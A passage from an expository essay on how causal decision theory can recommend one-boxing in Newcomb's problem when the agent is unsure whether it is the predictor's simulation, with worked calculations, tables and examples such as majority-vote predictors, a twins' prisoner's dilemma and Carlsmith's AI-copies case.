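2. The person deliberating therefore can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation.
3. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.
4. CDT has to count this effect, weighted by the probability that she is the simulation.

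Neal had written a paper on this idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. Scott Aaronson, who thinks predicting such a choice is as hard as copying the whole person, published the argument independently in a 2005 blog post.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, one-boxing instead of two-boxing gains $1,000,000. If she is the original, it loses $1,000. CDT therefore prefers one-boxing by

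0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

If c is the probability that she is the simulation, one-boxing is better when c × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − c) × 1,000. So c only has to exceed 1/1001, which is far below even odds.

Two-boxers can no longer appeal to an imaginary friend who looks into the opaque box and advises taking both boxes. As Neal points out, the friend may not be there if the agent is in a simulation. A friend who was there and understood the situation would tell the agent to take one box.

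The $499,500 is half of the $999,000 advantage that one-boxing has under FDT against a perfect copy. An FDT agent supposes that it sets both the forecast and the real choice, whereas a CDT agent controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

The simulation has to include everything the person might notice or use. Neal mentions someone who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. A detailed simulation of her thoughts could predict that choice. If she tosses a coin, the predictor has to simulate the coin as well.

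Neal accepts errors in the prediction as compatible with Newcomb's problem only if they have nothing to do with who is choosing. This is the case if the simulation is accurate but a careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. But if the simulation goes wrong whenever someone thinks of a particular argument, a person who has just thought of it has reason to doubt the forecast.

### A predictor that simulates half the time

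Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, apply the argument to a predictor with an accuracy of 75%. Such a predictor can work by tossing a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. On heads, it fills the box at random. The expected payoff is $750,000 for always one-boxing and $251,000 for always two-boxing.

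The question of how likely the agent is to be the simulation is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should think on waking that the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

Halfers say the probability of heads is 1/2 when Sleeping Beauty wakes, because she knew she would wake up whichever way the coin landed. In the predictor's case, they give tails a probability of 1/2 and divide it equally between the simulated and the real agent, so the probability of being the simulation is 1/4. Thirders count the average number of agents in each situation. An agent can be real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails, and these are equally common, so the probability of being the simulation is 1/3.

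CDT recommends one-boxing on either view, but the two can disagree when simulations are rare. Suppose the predictor simulates with probability s. A halfer's probability of being the simulation is s/2, and a thirder's is s/(1 + s). The table shows how much better one-boxing is than two-boxing:

| s | EDT and FDT | CDT with halfing | CDT with thirding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $999,000 | $499,500 | $499,500 |
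| 0.5 | $499,000 | $249,250 | $332,667 |
| 0.002 | $1,000 | $1 | $998 |
| 0.0015 | $500 | −$249 | $499 |

With thirding, CDT switches to two-boxing at s = 0.001, the same point as EDT and FDT. With halfing, it switches at about 0.002 and so gives up money for values of s between the two. More generally, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that CDT with thirding always accepts the policy that looks best beforehand if only exact copies of the agent depend on its policy.

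"Accepts" here means only that the policy is ratifiable, so an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. More than one policy can be ratifiable.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

A predictor with unreliable simulations might run several and combine the results. Neal argues that the agent may then do best by choosing at random. In the simplest case to calculate, three simulations reproduce the agent exactly, except that each makes its own coin tosses. The predictor fills the box if at least two simulations one-box.

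Let q be the probability that the agent two-boxes. The box is empty only if two or three simulations two-box, which has probability 3q² − 2q³. The expected payoff is therefore

1,000,000 × (1 − 3q² + 2q³) + 1,000 × q

For small q, this is about $1,000,000 + 1,000q − 3,000,000q². Occasional two-boxing earns part of the extra $1,000 at almost no risk, because a single two-boxing vote can't empty the box. The best value of q is about 1/6,000, which means one-boxing with probability 0.99983. On average, the agent then gains about 17 cents from two-boxing and loses about half of that to empty boxes, so it ends up with about 8 cents more than an agent that always one-boxes.

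Eight cents is trivial, but it reveals a problem for CDT. Suppose the agent is certain that it one-boxes everywhere. If it is one of the simulations, its vote makes no difference, because the other two will outvote it. If it is the real agent, two-boxing earns another $1,000. So it has a causal reason to two-box, which means that always one-boxing isn't ratifiable.

At q = 1/6,000, the reasons for one-boxing and two-boxing balance. The agent has a 3/4 probability of being a simulation. If it is one, its vote decides the outcome when the other two simulations disagree, which happens about once in 3,000 cases. One-boxing therefore gains an expected 3/4 × $1,000,000/3,000 = $250 from the possibility that the agent is a simulation, and loses an expected 1/4 × $1,000 = $250 from the possibility that it is real.

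Always two-boxing is ratifiable too, since a single vote can't fill the box either, and it pays only $1,000. It is the only ratifiable policy for a CDT agent that can't randomise. Such an agent would have one-boxed and received $1,000,000 if the predictor had run one simulation, but it has no reason to one-box when the predictor runs two more as a precaution.

Less reliable simulations can restore that reason. Suppose each one also reports the wrong choice with probability e, independently of the others. The votes then split more often, and always one-boxing becomes ratifiable once e is above about 1 in 6,000. It is also the best policy at that point, so randomising no longer has an advantage. With an error rate of 1%, an agent that always one-boxes expects about $999,702.

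### Replacing a predictor with simulations

These predictors are all easy to describe as simulations. Cooper and colleagues ask whether we can treat any predictor this way. They describe each one by a dependence function, F, which takes the agent's policy as its input and returns the policy of whatever depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, we can write p for the probability that the agent one-boxes and F(p) for the probability that the predictor fills the box:

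- one exact simulation: F(p) = p
- the 75% predictor: F(p) = 1/4 + p/2
- the majority of three simulations: F(p) = 3p² − 2p³

A finite number of simulations can reproduce F exactly only if F is a polynomial. Each simulation produces one choice, and the probability of any list of choices is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. For each list, the predictor fills the box with some probability, and F is the sum of these probabilities, each weighted by the probability of its list. Cooper and colleagues prove that N simulations are enough exactly when we can write F as a polynomial of degree at most N in the probabilities of the acts, with no negative coefficients.

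With two acts, nearly every polynomial qualifies. The exceptions are the non-constant ones that reach 0 or 1 somewhere strictly between p = 0 and p = 1. For example, suppose F(p) = 4p(1 − p), so that the box is certainly full if the agent tosses a fair coin and certainly empty if it always two-boxes. The second condition means the predictor must leave the box empty whenever all N simulations two-box. But if the agent tosses a fair coin, all N simulations will sometimes two-box, so the box can't be certainly full at p = 1/2.

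Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 points if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

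F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

We would get this if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Theodora runs six simulations over her two choices, so Dorothea assigns a probability of only 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. CDT with thirding then permits three policies: cooperating with probability 0.88 (expected score about 2.19), cooperating with probability 0.36 (about 1.68) and always defecting (about 2.08). The first is the best possible policy and the second is the worst possible, so CDT with these beliefs permits the best policy but doesn't single it out.

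In a second version, F contains a square root, so no finite number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. But Theodora can run N simulations and apply F to the fraction that cooperate. If F is continuous, the result gets as close to F as we like for every p at once as N grows. The best policies in these approximate problems also approach the best policies in the original. In this example, once N is large enough, CDT accepts only the best policy, which is always to cooperate. Dorothea is then almost certain that she is a simulation, but each simulation has very little influence.

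We have to use the limit with care, because Cooper and colleagues can make CDT accept almost any policy along the way by adding tiny wiggles to the approximations. The best policies are special because, for any choice of approximations, some sequence of accepted policies approaches them.

### Matching only the slope

If F is differentiable, the agent doesn't need a series of ever larger models. To apply CDT, it only needs to know whether a small departure from the expected policy would be an improvement, and a single model with the same value and slope as F at that policy is enough to determine this. The number of simulations in the model may differ between policies. The agent treats its policy as evidence about that number, not as a cause of it.

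Cooper and colleagues also give a version without simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gives being the real chooser a weight of 1 and being the predictor a weight of w, which can be any number that is large enough. If it is the predictor, its choice changes the probability of a full box by F′(p)/w, where F′(p) is the slope. One-boxing is then better than two-boxing by

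w/(1 + w) × F′(p)/w × 1,000,000 − 1/(1 + w) × 1,000 = (1,000,000 × F′(p) − 1,000)/(1 + w)

CDT recommends one-boxing when the slope is above 0.001. The weight w affects the size of one-boxing's advantage but not its sign. For the 75% predictor, the slope is 1/2 everywhere, so CDT recommends one-boxing. If w = 1, the agent gives even odds to being the simulation, and the expected advantage of one-boxing is $249,500.

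In general, CDT with these beliefs accepts a policy exactly when the expected payoff calculated beforehand doesn't slope upwards in any direction from it. The best policy always passes this test, but a policy that is only better than its neighbours, such as always two-boxing against the majority vote, can pass too. Even the worst policy passes if the slope there is zero, which is why CDT accepts cooperating with probability 0.36 in the first version of the twins' game.

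### Predictors that jump

The method fails when F jumps. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. The agent values good wine at 1, no wine at 0 and poisoned wine at −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

An agent that expects to follow this policy believes the wine is safe. If it is the real drinker, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the predictor, poisoning the wine would do no harm, because the real agent won't drink it. Either way, it has no reason to abstain and may have a reason to drink, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

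This result holds for any beliefs that meet two mild conditions, so it doesn't depend on thirding. First, the agent must give some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and regard its choice as affecting what that copy does. Second, it must give no probability to situations that its policy rules out, such as facing poisoned wine when it never drinks.

F also jumps for the predictor that learns only the agent's probabilities and fills the box if one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. An agent could exploit this predictor by one-boxing just 51% of the time, but a CDT agent would not keep to that probability. The slope of F at 0.51 is zero, so the possibility of being the predictor gives the agent no reason to one-box, while the possibility of being the real agent gives it a reason to two-box. The same is true at every other probability except one half, where the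 slope is undefined. Always two-boxing, which earns $1,000, is stable.

The simulation must also randomise independently of the real agent. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to open one of two boxes. The predictor runs a simulation and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't open, or in a random box if the simulation opens neither. If the simulated and real agents randomise separately, opening a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If they share the same coin tosses, any box the real agent opens is empty, so the best policy is to open neither. CDT rejects this policy, because an agent that expects its simulation to open neither box expects to profit from paying $1 for an even chance of $3.

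### Does a rough model have a point of view?

One objection is that a crude model, such as a table of regional averages, has no point of view, so an agent could not wonder whether she was that model. Neal accepts this limit. He thinks CDT rightly recommends one-boxing when the predictor simulates people's thoughts and two-boxing when it only sorts them into categories.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that consciousness may not matter, and that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves. An agent that believes the predictor's forecast will exactly match its choice could then treat the forecast as the act of an exact copy, even if the predictor never ran a simulation. This is plausible for an agent that is a program, because a program can be uncertain about which run of its code is the current one without having experiences in either run.

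It is harder to accept for the general method. Against the 75% predictor, a weight of 1 gives the agent a 1/2 probability of being the predictor, and a weight of 2 gives it 2/3. Both weights lead to the same advice, and no fact about the predictor favours either. Likewise, in the simulation models, adding simulations whose results the predictor ignores makes the agent less likely to be real but doesn't change which policies CDT accepts. Cooper and colleagues say they aim to find beliefs that justify good policies. That is a reasonable project, but a causal decision theorist will want grounds for such beliefs that don't come from the advice they produce.

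The method also takes F from the agent's evidence and does not specify how the dependence arises. It therefore applies even if the predictor looks only at genes, as long as the agent regards its policy as evidence about the forecast. CDT can then one-box in cases where FDT, as usually interpreted, would not.

A more practical test uses a predictor that simulates only the first 1,000 of the agent's 2,000 steps and predicts that the agent will choose whatever it is leaning towards at that point. At step 500, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, so it has a causal reason to lean towards one-boxing. At step 1,500, if it knows where the predictor stopped, it knows that it is real, so it takes both boxes, as an EDT agent would, and gets $1,001,000.

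Any other visible difference between the agent and the simulation has the same effect. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear shoes of different colours. If each twin assigns probability only to situations in which she would see the shoes she actually sees, she knows which twin she is, and CDT recommends defecting however alike they are otherwise.

### Whose money does the simulation want?

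The simulated agent won't be able to spend the million. Neal deals with this by supposing that the simulated agent sympathizes with the real person, or that the person always intended to give the money to charity. Without an assumption like these, the simulated agent gains nothing by one-boxing. At even odds of being the simulation, CDT then prefers two-boxing by $500, because only the real choice matters.

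However, one-boxing can be better even if the simulated agent has only a little sympathy for the real one. If it values a dollar for the real agent at k dollars of its own, then at even odds of being the simulation, one-boxing is better whenever k is above 0.001. The problem also disappears for a program whose goal is to increase the balance of a particular bank account, because the program has the same goal wherever it runs. The problem is most serious for a perfectly selfish person, who would have to decide whether "my money" includes money that goes to the person she is a simulation of.

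The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a case without predictors. Two deterministic AI systems are exact copies of each other, far apart and with identical inputs. Each wants money only for itself and can either take $1,000 or send the other $1,000,000. They will certainly make the same choice, so each ends up with $1,000,000 if they send and $1,000 if they take.

Being unsure which twin it is doesn't lead a CDT agent to send. Either twin gains $1,000 for itself by taking and nothing by sending, so both take, while EDT and FDT recommend sending.

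We could recover the earlier answer by counting only the first twin's money. The agent is equally likely to be the second twin, whose gift would bring the first twin $1,000,000, or the first twin, who loses $1,000 by sending. Sending is then better by $499,500 in expectation, as in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues do something similar when Dorothea considers that she might be one of Theodora's simulations but still counts only Dorothea's points. Carlsmith's twins don't share a goal like this, because the second wants money for itself. If they did, for instance because both wanted the money to go to the same charity, then under CDT each should send the money even if it knew which twin it was.
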